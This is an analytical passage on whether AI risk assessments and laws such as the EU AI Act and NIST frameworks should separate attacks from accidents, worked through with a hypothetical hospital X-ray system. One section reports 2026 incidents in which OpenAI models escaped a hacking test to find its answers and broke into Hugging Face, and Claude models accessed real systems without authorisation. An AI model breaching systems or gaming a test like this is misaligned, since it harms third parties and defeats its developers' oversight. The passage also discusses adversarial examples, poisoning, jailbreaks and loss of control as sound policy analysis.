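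Critics saw this kind of imbalance when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and neglect systems that malfunction. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the plane is safe. The change shows that a public body's priorities can shift towards attackers, but it is only indirect evidence about joint assessment, because the government changed the institute's remit and did not merge two teams.

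Supporters of joint assessment can reply that a single process may require separate findings, as NIS 2 does for malicious acts. Assessors of the X-ray system could be required to report its error rate on unaltered images from each make of scanner, and its error rate when an attacker with specified powers alters those images. They would make one decision, but anyone could see both results and question how the assessors had weighed them.

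Separate findings would also help with watermarks, the hidden marks that some developers put in AI-generated text and images so that software can recognise them. Qi and colleagues think watermarks are useful when nobody is trying to remove them, but that perfect protection against deliberate removal may be impossible. They criticise policymakers for writing rules suited to the first situation and expecting them to solve the second. Policymakers would be less likely to make that mistake if assessors had to report on both.

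Requiring a section in a report doesn't guarantee that someone competent will write it. An organisation could merge its teams, lose its only security specialist and still produce a page on attacks. The reply therefore works only if people with the right skills carry out each part of the assessment, which supporters of separate assessments also want.

### What the two sides disagree about

Hardly anyone on either side of this debate wants to replace the two sets of results with a single score. The sides differ mainly over when the specialists should start working together and who should settle conflicts between them.

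Suppose the hospital is considering a filter that blocks most altered images but also rejects 2% of genuine ones, which then have to wait for a radiologist. If the assessments are separate, the security team may recommend the filter and the safety team may object, leaving a manager to choose between them. In a joint assessment, the specialists would compare the delays with the expected harm from attacks before making a recommendation.

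Two teams that exchange reports could probably handle the filter, because each would see a reason to raise it. The flaw in the exposure settings would be harder for them to handle, because each team had dismissed its half of the problem as minor and might leave it out of its report. The more often dangers arise from such combinations, the stronger the case for having the specialists work from the same diagram from the start.

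## The case against sorting failures by intent

The two teams that dismissed the flaw in the exposure settings had each looked for only one kind of cause, either chance or malice. Some critics think an assessment shouldn't start by asking which it was, because motives are often unclear and the same flaw can do the same harm whoever triggers it.

### Jokes, carelessness and cut corners

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give examples of the curious and joking users whom Qi and colleagues place in a grey area. For *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, and found a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The paper calls the people who fooled the app attackers. This fits the definition used here, since they were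 trying to make the app fail, but the word then covers both someone who photographs a dog in a costume and someone who forges an insurance claim. A person who photographed a traffic cone for no particular reason might have got the same wrong answer.

People also make systems fail without trying to. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, cite press reports that police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. The officers weren't attacking the software, but they did this too often for "accident" to describe it well.

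Developers' decisions can be just as hard to classify. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) describes most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) as "structural", like climate change, and mentions teams racing their rivals who talk themselves into cutting corners on safety. Sorting by intent would still count any resulting harm as accidental, which puts the hospital manager who skipped the scanner tests in the same category as one who tested thoroughly and was unlucky. An investigator would want to separate those two managers, but asking whether either meant harm would not help.

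These examples are mainly evidence against using intent to classify failures after they happen, because testers can try strange photographs without guessing why a user might send them.

### The vandal and the wind

Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising research on attacks. Well over fifty papers had studied an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. In one popular scenario, subtle changes to a stop sign fool a self-driving car. A vandal could get the same result by knocking the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

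An attacker or the wind can knock over a stop sign. A self-driving car has to cope with the missing sign in both cases, and its designers can work on the problem without knowing which cause to expect.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Suppose the hospital's X-ray system wrongly reports disease in 2% of healthy chests. The dishonest clinic could submit 1,000 genuine X-rays of healthy patients, receive about 20 false reports and bill the insurer for treating those 20 people. An honest clinic would get the same reports from the same images. In both cases, the vendor can reduce the problem by making the system more accurate. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed instead made models less accurate on unaltered images in return for resistance to small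 changes.

Those defences could also be narrow. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. It had held up against limited changes to each pixel, but when they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, as a slip of the pen might, they needed a median of only six tries to cause an error.

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and they want researchers to describe attackers more realistically. Their examples support the claim that attackers can often exploit mistakes the system would make anyway, but Gilmer and colleagues do not conclude that intent is irrelevant.

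### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues raise the more basic problem that many AI products don't work. They took 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had reportedly failed and caused harm, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Some systems had been given an impossible task, such as judging criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed after deployment or could not do what their sellers claimed. In their scheme, attacks are one of three kinds of failure after deployment, along with changed conditions and unexpected uses.

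In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could switch off with a wave of the hand, after finding that the sensor could also respond when nobody meant to turn it off. Nothing prevented an accidental shutdown, so Raji and colleagues classify this engineering failure as a missing safety feature, a label that describes what the engineers need to add.

They also complain that people who warn about malicious use tend to assume the product works. New York's transit authority ran a facial recognition trial with a reported error rate of 100%, so there would have been little point in asking how a criminal might evade it. Similarly, if the X-ray system missed most collapsed lungs on the old scanner, the hospital could reject it without having a red team test it.

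This is a good argument for checking first that a system works. It is weaker evidence of how often attackers cause harm, because Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed. The insurance claim with a stranger's X-ray would not have qualified, since the system read that image correctly. In 2022 the researchers also called it "extremely premature" to worry about people losing control of autonomous AI, a judgement that has since dated.

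### An intrusion with no human attacker

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability.

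Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI later said its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that an investigation by METR, an AI research institute, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days.

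Descriptions of the Hugging Face breach changed as people learned more. On 16 July, before Hugging Face knew whose models were responsible, it wrote of an "attacker" and said it had informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) described it as a mistake. By September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", but now attributed it to models that used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks.

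None of the usual labels fits the incident well. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, but no person had wanted one. From OpenAI's side it looks more like an accident, although the models were deliberately breaking into computers. It was not misuse either, because OpenAI had meant them to attack only test targets. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the idea that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

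A second case shows why it would be awkward to classify such events by what the model intended. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* quotes Anthropic as saying that one model had assumed its surroundings were simulated, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

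OpenAI's models went outside the test to get the answers, while at least one of Anthropic's apparently mistook a real computer for part of the exercise. That difference matters to a developer who has to correct the models' behaviour, but the computers' owners had to deal with unauthorised access in either case.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, would still keep human attackers separate. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Martin (2026) says that people often conflate two questions, what malicious hackers can do with AI and what happens when people lose control of AI agents. Developers can decide how much freedom to give an agent, but they have no such power over a hostile state. This is a sound reason to ask who controls the source of the danger, which differs slightly from asking whether anyone wanted the harm.

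### Misuse and misalignment

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, makes a related argument against separating misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system decides by itself to do bad things. Ngo expects that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to act on its own. After that first instruction, the agent's behaviour could look much the same as if it had started without one.

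The technical work overlaps too. A company that monitors users for misuse needs many of the same tools to monitor its models. Detecting a model that will later turn against its developers resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted to change a model's behaviour. An AI system that messages another to make it misbehave poses a similar problem to a person who writes a jailbreak.

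Ngo thinks the size and position of the group behind the danger often matter more. Restricting access to a model might hinder terrorists who want a biological weapon, but a state could have its own model and might be the greater threat. Ngo therefore suggests thinking in terms of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders could oppose such a group without knowing whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge.

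Ngo wants to stop asking whether a person or an AI system is pursuing the harmful goal. This is not an argument for merging attacks with accidents, because a misaligned coalition still has a goal. The new scanner has no goal, so Ngo's scheme doesn't cover it.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already found these categories less helpful when applied to particular scenarios. For example, AI might give one group what they want by using up future or distant resources that they don't care about. This damage could happen without anyone wanting it and without any malfunction.

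### Other ways to sort

An organisation that gives up intent still has to sort its failures somehow. It could go by the defect, by who could have prevented the harm, or by the control that would have stopped it. For the hospital and the insurer, the results might look like this:

| What happened | Defect in the X-ray system | Who could have prevented it | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
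| The system misses enlarged hearts on the new scanner's images | Its training images came from too few kinds of scanner | The hospital or the vendor | A trial on images from the new scanner |
| A clinic alters the pixels of an image | Tiny changes can reverse its answer | The insurer or the vendor | A scanner that signs each image before anyone can edit it |
| A healthy person submits a stranger's X-ray | None | The insurer | A comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays |
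| Rare exposure settings produce a false healthy report | It relies on settings it should ignore | The vendor | Removing the settings before the model reads the file |

Sorting by defect works best for the exposure settings. They get a single entry, whether the combination occurred by chance or a clinic entered it on purpose, and the vendor can see what to repair. But the stranger's X-ray gets no entry. The vendor also can't tell from the entry for the settings whether to expect one false report a year or a thousand, because that depends on whether anyone is exploiting the settings.

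Asking who could have prevented the harm draws attention to the insurer, which a list of the system's defects would miss. The question also suits the July 2026 incidents, since OpenAI ran the test that its models escaped, and Anthropic shared a misunderstanding with its partner. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued companies that failed to secure customers' data against unknown attackers, and Raji and colleagues think this consumer protection precedent means it could also act on foreseeable AI failures that outsiders helped to cause.

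However, several parties could usually have done something to prevent a failure, and it is easy to say afterwards what they should have done. The clinic, too, could have prevented the failure by leaving the image unaltered. Whoever fills in that column can leave out wrongdoers only by deciding who they are, which again requires judging intent. Legal responsibility is a further question, and lawyers in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) considered it unsettled for the Hugging Face breach.

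Sorting failures by the control that would address them is probably the most useful approach for a hospital deciding what to buy or change. Having a radiologist look at every X-ray would help with both the missed enlarged hearts and the altered image, but not with the stranger's X-ray, because it shows real disease. Sorting by control therefore groups an accident with an attack and puts a case of misuse in a separate category.

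But a list of controls can go out of date. Once fraudsters learn that the insurer compares new X-rays with old ones, they may choose patients with no earlier X-rays.

### Causes that respond to a defence

Attackers' ability to adapt is the main argument against ignoring their intentions. Gilmer and colleagues explain it in terms of who moves first. If an attacker chooses a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples and train on them, much as the hospital could with images from the new scanner. If the attacker can study the finished model before choosing a method, the old examples may not help the defender predict the new ones.

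Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors in the paper itself. They expect a model that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs to be easier to attack. He argues that this share usually doesn't matter, and that attackers care more about whether they can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. An attacker can use a single step of the pixel method described earlier to produce an altered image that very probably fools an undefended model, even though such images take up essentially none of the space of possible images.

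Goodfellow also thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever appear and too pessimistic to assume that one is always present. In one example from the paper, a model trained to resist a particular pixel attack was a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

None of this requires knowing why someone is attacking. The dishonest clinic can learn from a failed attempt, and so can a person playing with Not Hotdog. An AI agent may also keep searching after its first approach fails, as OpenAI's models did when they used substantial computing power to look for a way onto the internet. When planning its tests, the hospital can therefore ask whether the source of a problem could adapt to a defence, as the clinic could and the new scanner could not, without deciding whether anyone means harm.

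Motive still helps predict how long someone will keep trying. A person fooling an app for fun will probably lose interest, but a clinic that earns money from every false report has a reason to continue for years.

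## Whether the EU AI Act keeps the two apart

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates attacks from accidents mainly in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems. The Act's main safety duties apply to these systems. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk. The hospital's X-ray system would normally be high-risk too, because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale.

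### Errors in one paragraph, attackers in the next

The first paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life but doesn't rank the three. A vendor therefore can't use it to decide whether to sell system A from the earlier comparison, which misread fewer unaltered images, or system B, which held up better against attack.

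Paragraph 2 calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the vendor to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor tested and that users can expect. A hospital choosing between A and B should therefore be able to see how well each one withstands errors and, separately, attacks.

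Under paragraph 4, a system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside it or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. For the X-ray system, this could mean a damaged image file or a technician who enters the wrong patient's age. The paragraph covers the new scanner less clearly, because the scanner works perfectly and so is neither an error nor a fault, although its images are inconsistent with the training images. Recital 75, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, adds "unexpected situations", which fits the scanner better. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

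Paragraph 4 suggests backups and fail-safe plans, such as sending every X-ray to a radiologist when the system receives images unlike those it was trained on. The paragraph also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the X-ray system retrains itself on signed reports, and busy radiologists tend to sign whatever it outputs. Its mistakes would then become training data, and the vendor has to prevent or reduce that feedback.

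Paragraph 5 deals with "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the vendor must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a ready-made component that the vendor uses in training
- adversarial examples, such as the altered X-ray
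- confidentiality attacks, such as finding out whether a patient's scan was in the training data
- "model flaws"

Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They find that both paragraphs require much the same thing, resilience against disruptions to the system's performance, but differ in whether someone intended the disruption. Paragraph 4 does not explicitly require the errors to be unintended, so this reading depends on the contrast with paragraph 5.

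### Where the wording is uneven

Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act's requirements for the two are uneven. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attackers. This wording seems to require more effort against accidents, but a lawyer could argue the reverse, that "resilient" is an absolute demand and "as possible" is a concession. Neither argument is decisive, because the article's first paragraph requires only an appropriate level of resilience to each. In its non-binding summary of the article, the Commission ignores the difference and writes that systems "should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults".

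Paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures", but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Defending a system from attack often depends on how people work as well. For example, a vendor might limit who can add images to the training set, or require two engineers to approve any change to the model. A vendor who read paragraph 5 literally could leave such rules out of its compliance work.

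The term "model flaws" is harder to interpret because the Act doesn't define it. The other items on the list describe things that attackers do, but a flaw can exist without an attacker. The term could mean only flaws that an attacker can exploit, since the paragraph begins with unauthorised third parties. It could also mean any defect in the model, including its failure to recognise enlarged hearts in the new scanner's images, in which case much of paragraph 4 would fall under cybersecurity as well. The Commission's summary doesn't clarify the term, since it mentions poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches but not model flaws.

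The Act is also unclear about who counts as an attacker. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised" third parties, but recital 76 refers to "malicious" ones. A teenager who tricks a chatbot for fun may be unauthorised without being malicious. An employee of the vendor who deliberately corrupts the training data is malicious but hardly a third party. The article's wording probably fits the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face better than the recital's, because they had no authorisation but nobody had wanted them to do it.

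Recital 27 groups attacks and accidents under a single term, "technical robustness and safety", which covers both problems in general and attempts by third parties to alter a system for unlawful use.

### How attacks moved out of "robustness"

Nolte and colleagues trace the wording to 2019, when an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. One of the group's seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, covered resilience to attack as well as accuracy, reliability and fallback plans. Recital 27 still uses this older grouping because it summarises those guidelines.

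The Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out its plans for a law, listed attacks and errors under a single heading, "robustness and accuracy". Systems would have to cope with errors and inconsistencies and resist both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate their data or algorithms.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act named cybersecurity in the title of Article 15 and gave it a separate paragraph. That paragraph and the one on errors required resilience in the same terms. During negotiations over the final text, lawmakers added the phrase "as resilient as possible" and the reference to organisational measures, but only to the paragraph on errors.

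This history makes it less likely that the legislators meant to be stricter about accidents than about attacks. They may have improved one paragraph without making the same changes to the other. But the history does suggest that the Commission separated accidents from attacks deliberately, because the documents it started from combined them.

### Proving security under other laws

A vendor can sometimes use other EU laws to show that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. One is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a system of European security certificates. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a suitable certificate is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers.

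Nolte and colleagues point out a mismatch between the Cybersecurity Act and the AI Act's paragraph about attackers. The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as protecting networks, information systems and people from cyber threats, which can be any circumstance, event or action that could do damage, including a burst pipe in a server room. A vendor could therefore show compliance with that paragraph using a certificate that rests partly on protection from accidents.

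The vendor is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements only "as far as the certificate covers them." A certificate showing that the X-ray system's data would survive a flood or a stolen password therefore creates no presumption about altered pixels. But someone has to read the certificate closely enough to notice the gap. The certificate also creates no presumption about robustness, even where it covers accidental faults.

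The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software or connect to a network, offers another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Suppose a program that sorts job applications falls under both laws. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats the program as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, the company selling it handles vulnerabilities as that law requires, and the company's declaration of conformity shows that the program reaches the level of protection in Article 15.

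Article 12 expressly leaves accuracy and robustness out of this arrangement, so the company would still need evidence that the program works on inputs such as CVs in an unfamiliar layout. This is one of the clearest places where EU law separates attacks from accidents, because even good evidence that a program resists attacks does not count as evidence that it avoids errors.

The X-ray vendor can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes devices covered by the EU's medical-device rules. For other products, the law's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission announced the first supporting standard in November 2026, in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

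### General-purpose models

The distinction is weaker in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable of the large models that other companies build products on, and their effects could be severe and spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, but the purpose differs from that of Article 15. Testing the X-ray system with altered images shows whether an attacker can make it fail. Testers of a general-purpose model may instead attack it to find out what harm it could do to other people, for example by helping someone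 build a weapon.

Nolte and colleagues observe that Article 55 contains no robustness requirement. Suppose the X-ray vendor uses a model covered by Article 55 to read referral letters and write reports, and the model sometimes misunderstands an unusual abbreviation. Article 15 requires the vendor to deal with the error, but Article 55 does not require the model's developer to fix it unless it contributes to a systemic risk. Article 53 does require the developer to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations.

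The Act also uses "cybersecurity" more broadly than usual for these models. Under Recital 115, their protection should take account of accidental leaks and ways around safety measures, as well as theft and cyberattacks. If an engineer puts a model on a public website by mistake, that therefore counts as a cybersecurity problem even without an attack.

The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drew up in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter singles out four risks for them to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the AI. The first two mainly concern misuse, but loss of control could happen without anyone intending it.

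The Code has separate commitments on "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations". Safety mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers, and they must withstand jailbreaks and similar pressure. Security mitigations protect the model from theft and from unauthorised access or release. Developers must say which attackers they are preparing for, including insiders.

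The Code treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of safety. But Article 15 puts inputs designed to make a model fail under cybersecurity, and recital 115 does the same for getting around safety measures. A company could therefore have to file the same jailbreak work under safety for one product and cybersecurity for another. This is awkward but not necessarily harmful, as long as neither the safety team nor the cybersecurity team assumes that the other has done the work.

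The Code also asks developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Each developer describes the allocation in a "Safety and Security Framework". The responsibilities don't depend on whether a risk comes from an attacker, so one executive could own a risk whatever its source.

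### The draft standards

Article 15 doesn't specify how many altered images an X-ray system has to withstand, or how much accuracy it may lose on a new scanner. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write more detailed standards. Following them is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and vendors who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

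Robustness and cybersecurity have separate drafts, written by different working groups, one for trustworthiness and one for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for comment first, in a version dated May 2026.

That draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), fills one of the gaps that Nolte and colleagues found. Its scope covers "organizational and technical solutions", although the organisational controls listed in an annex are only recommendations. It also includes measures for "model flaws", divided into the same five steps as those for poisoning: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

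The draft's definitions are less consistent about intent. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", following recital 76, but defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, with no mention of malice. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. Article 15 refers to inputs "designed" to cause a mistake, but under the draft's definition a speck of dust on the scanner could produce an adversarial example. The definition would also exclude large changes, such as the line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across a handwritten digit, even when an attacker made them.

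The robustness standard is further behind. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* listed "Accuracy and robustness" as prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series on trustworthiness, and reported that its working group was about to send a final version to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed part 2 as "Transparency". According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work formally began on 4 August on accuracy as part 4 and robustness as a separate part 5.

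Anyone looking for the robustness draft can easily find the wrong document. DIN's page for part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of a standard on transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers to the old part 2. The guide is not binding, but vendors can use it until the harmonised standards are ready.

A finished robustness standard may still be too general. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that nobody can judge robustness without saying which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. For the X-ray system, this might mean that the share of collapsed lungs it detects should stay stable when the scanner changes. A system for sorting job applications would need a different specification. The paper found that the planned standards, which apply across all industries,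 lacked this detail, and it proposes adding layers for particular uses. Its criticism predates the new robustness project, so the final text could still address it.

CEN and CENELEC have also decided to speed up the work. If a draft is well received in the public consultation, they can skip the formal vote and publish it. According to CEN and CENELEC (2025), comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. The speck-of-dust definition could therefore remain in the first published standard even if someone has already objected to it.

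### When the duties begin

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for many of the high-risk rules, including Article 15, but an amendment usually called the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for sorting job applications. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices like the X-ray system. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays outside these rules until its maker significantly changes the design.

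The duties on general-purpose models in Article 55 were not delayed. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. As of December 2026, the developer of a large language model therefore has a legal duty to protect it from theft, while the X-ray vendor has no duty yet under Article 15 to protect its product from altered images. Other laws, including the EU's medical-device rules, may require the vendor to do so.

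The extra time may be enough for some of the standards. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for a quality management standard in October 2026. That standard had reached public consultation about a year earlier and at first failed to win enough support. At the same pace, the cybersecurity draft would be ready around mid-2027. The robustness standard started its new project later and could be close to the December deadline, although its drafters can build on the earlier text.

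### One decision about risk

The Act distinguishes attacks from accidents most clearly in the evidence it requires. A vendor must show that its system copes with errors and that it resists attackers. The distinction is less clear when the vendor has to decide whether the system is safe enough to sell, because Article 9 requires a single risk management process that covers both. This resembles the FDA's advice on medical devices, which is to assess the two separately but decide about them together.

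Article 9 also requires the vendor to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), notes that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". If the vendor designed the X-ray system for adults, using it on children would count as misuse whether hospital staff did so by mistake or to save time.

Article 9, however, mostly does not cover the fraudulent insurance claim, because the article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the insurer loses only money. If a clinic tries to get the same payment by altering pixels, Article 15 still requires the system to resist the attempt, though the vendor can adjust its defences to the size of the risk. The Act's treatment of a fraud therefore depends on whether the fraudster interfered with the system, even when the result is the same.

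The risk management draft, prEN 18228, was also out for comment in 2026. Under the draft, vendors set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then judge the overall risk that remains after all their safeguards. The X-ray vendor could add the missed diagnoses from accidents to those from attacks at this step, though the draft measures risk partly by the probability of harm, which is hard to estimate for attacks.

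The two drafts also differ in whose harm they consider. A note in the cybersecurity draft connects risk with harm "to an organization", while the risk management draft does not cover managing risks that organisations face. If a competitor copied the X-ray model, the vendor could lose a lot of money without any patient being harmed, whereas a report that wrongly called a patient healthy might kill the patient and cost the vendor little. A security team that scored both by the harm to the company would have to score them again before the wider assessment could use the results.

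Either chance or a dishonest clinic could trigger the flaw in the exposure settings. Under Article 15, it could count as an error that the system should withstand, a vulnerability that outsiders can exploit, or a model flaw. The risk management process ought to bring these categories together, so that the vendor assesses the flaw as a single defect.

Whether the EU AI Act will keep attacks and accidents apart depends partly on the final standards. The introduction to the CEN and CENELEC cybersecurity draft says the risks it covers "can be considered within the overall AI system risk management process". In standards, "can" means that something is possible, not required. A later clause covers the link to the system's other risk controls, and the final version could make that link compulsory.

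## Whether the NIST frameworks keep the two apart

The closest US equivalent to the EU's draft standards is a set of guides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The main guide is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is voluntary, so a hospital can follow all, some or none of it. The hospital also decides how much risk to accept.

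### Reliable, safe and secure

In NIST's framework, the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The three most relevant here are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient".

NIST puts robustness under "valid and reliable". A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that its designers did not anticipate. An X-ray system that read the new scanner's images as accurately as the old one's would be robust in this sense. The passage doesn't mention attackers, so NIST, like the drafters of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, seems to use the word mainly for accidents.

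NIST puts attacks under "secure and resilient", and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns. It calls a system secure if its protections preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. That definition fits theft better than it fits the altered X-ray, because the dishonest clinic doesn't have to break into anything. A security team that checked only for unauthorised access could miss adversarial examples, even though NIST lists them in the same paragraph.

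NIST's treatment of resilience makes the two even harder to separate. Resilient systems can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use", which could include the new scanner's arrival. NIST also extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use" and says that security includes resilience. By these definitions, a change of scanner can be a security matter, so one assessor could classify it under reliability and another under security, and both could cite the framework.

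NIST gives "safe" its own heading and defines it by the result. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. So if the X-ray system misses a collapsed lung, the miss counts against its safety whether a scanner or a clinic caused it.

Qi and colleagues point out that NIST advises readers to take cues on safety from fields such as transport and healthcare, but recommends its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. If the hospital had separate safety and security teams, the two teams would start from guidance written by different professions.

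### The X-ray system in the four functions

The second half of the framework divides the work into four functions. Governing means setting rules and responsibilities. Mapping means working out how people will use the system and what could go wrong. Measuring covers the testing, and managing means deciding what to do about the results. A hospital that planned for both accidents and attacks might record them like this:

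| Function | The new scanner | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Who rechecks the system when equipment changes | Who tests the system against attackers |
| Map | Which scanners the hospital uses, and on which patients | Who sends images from outside, and what they could gain by altering them |
| Measure | The error rate on each make of scanner | The error rate on images that a tester has altered |
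| Manage | A radiologist reads the new scanner's images until the vendor retrains the model | The hospital accepts only images with a valid signature from the scanner |

The hospital would have to come up with much of the right-hand column on its own. The items on governing call for clear roles and a team with varied expertise, but none specifically calls for someone who knows how attackers work.

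Mapping could go wrong for a different reason. NIST defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and suggests estimating both from sources such as expected use, past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. These sources are good for assessing a change of scanner, because other hospitals have changed scanners before. But if nobody has ever caught a clinic altering X-rays, an assessor who relied on past cases could enter a probability close to zero. It would be more useful here to ask how easily someone could exploit a weakness, as the FDA does for medical devices. A bad estimate could also affect the first decision on whether to go ahead, which NIST expects mapping to inform.

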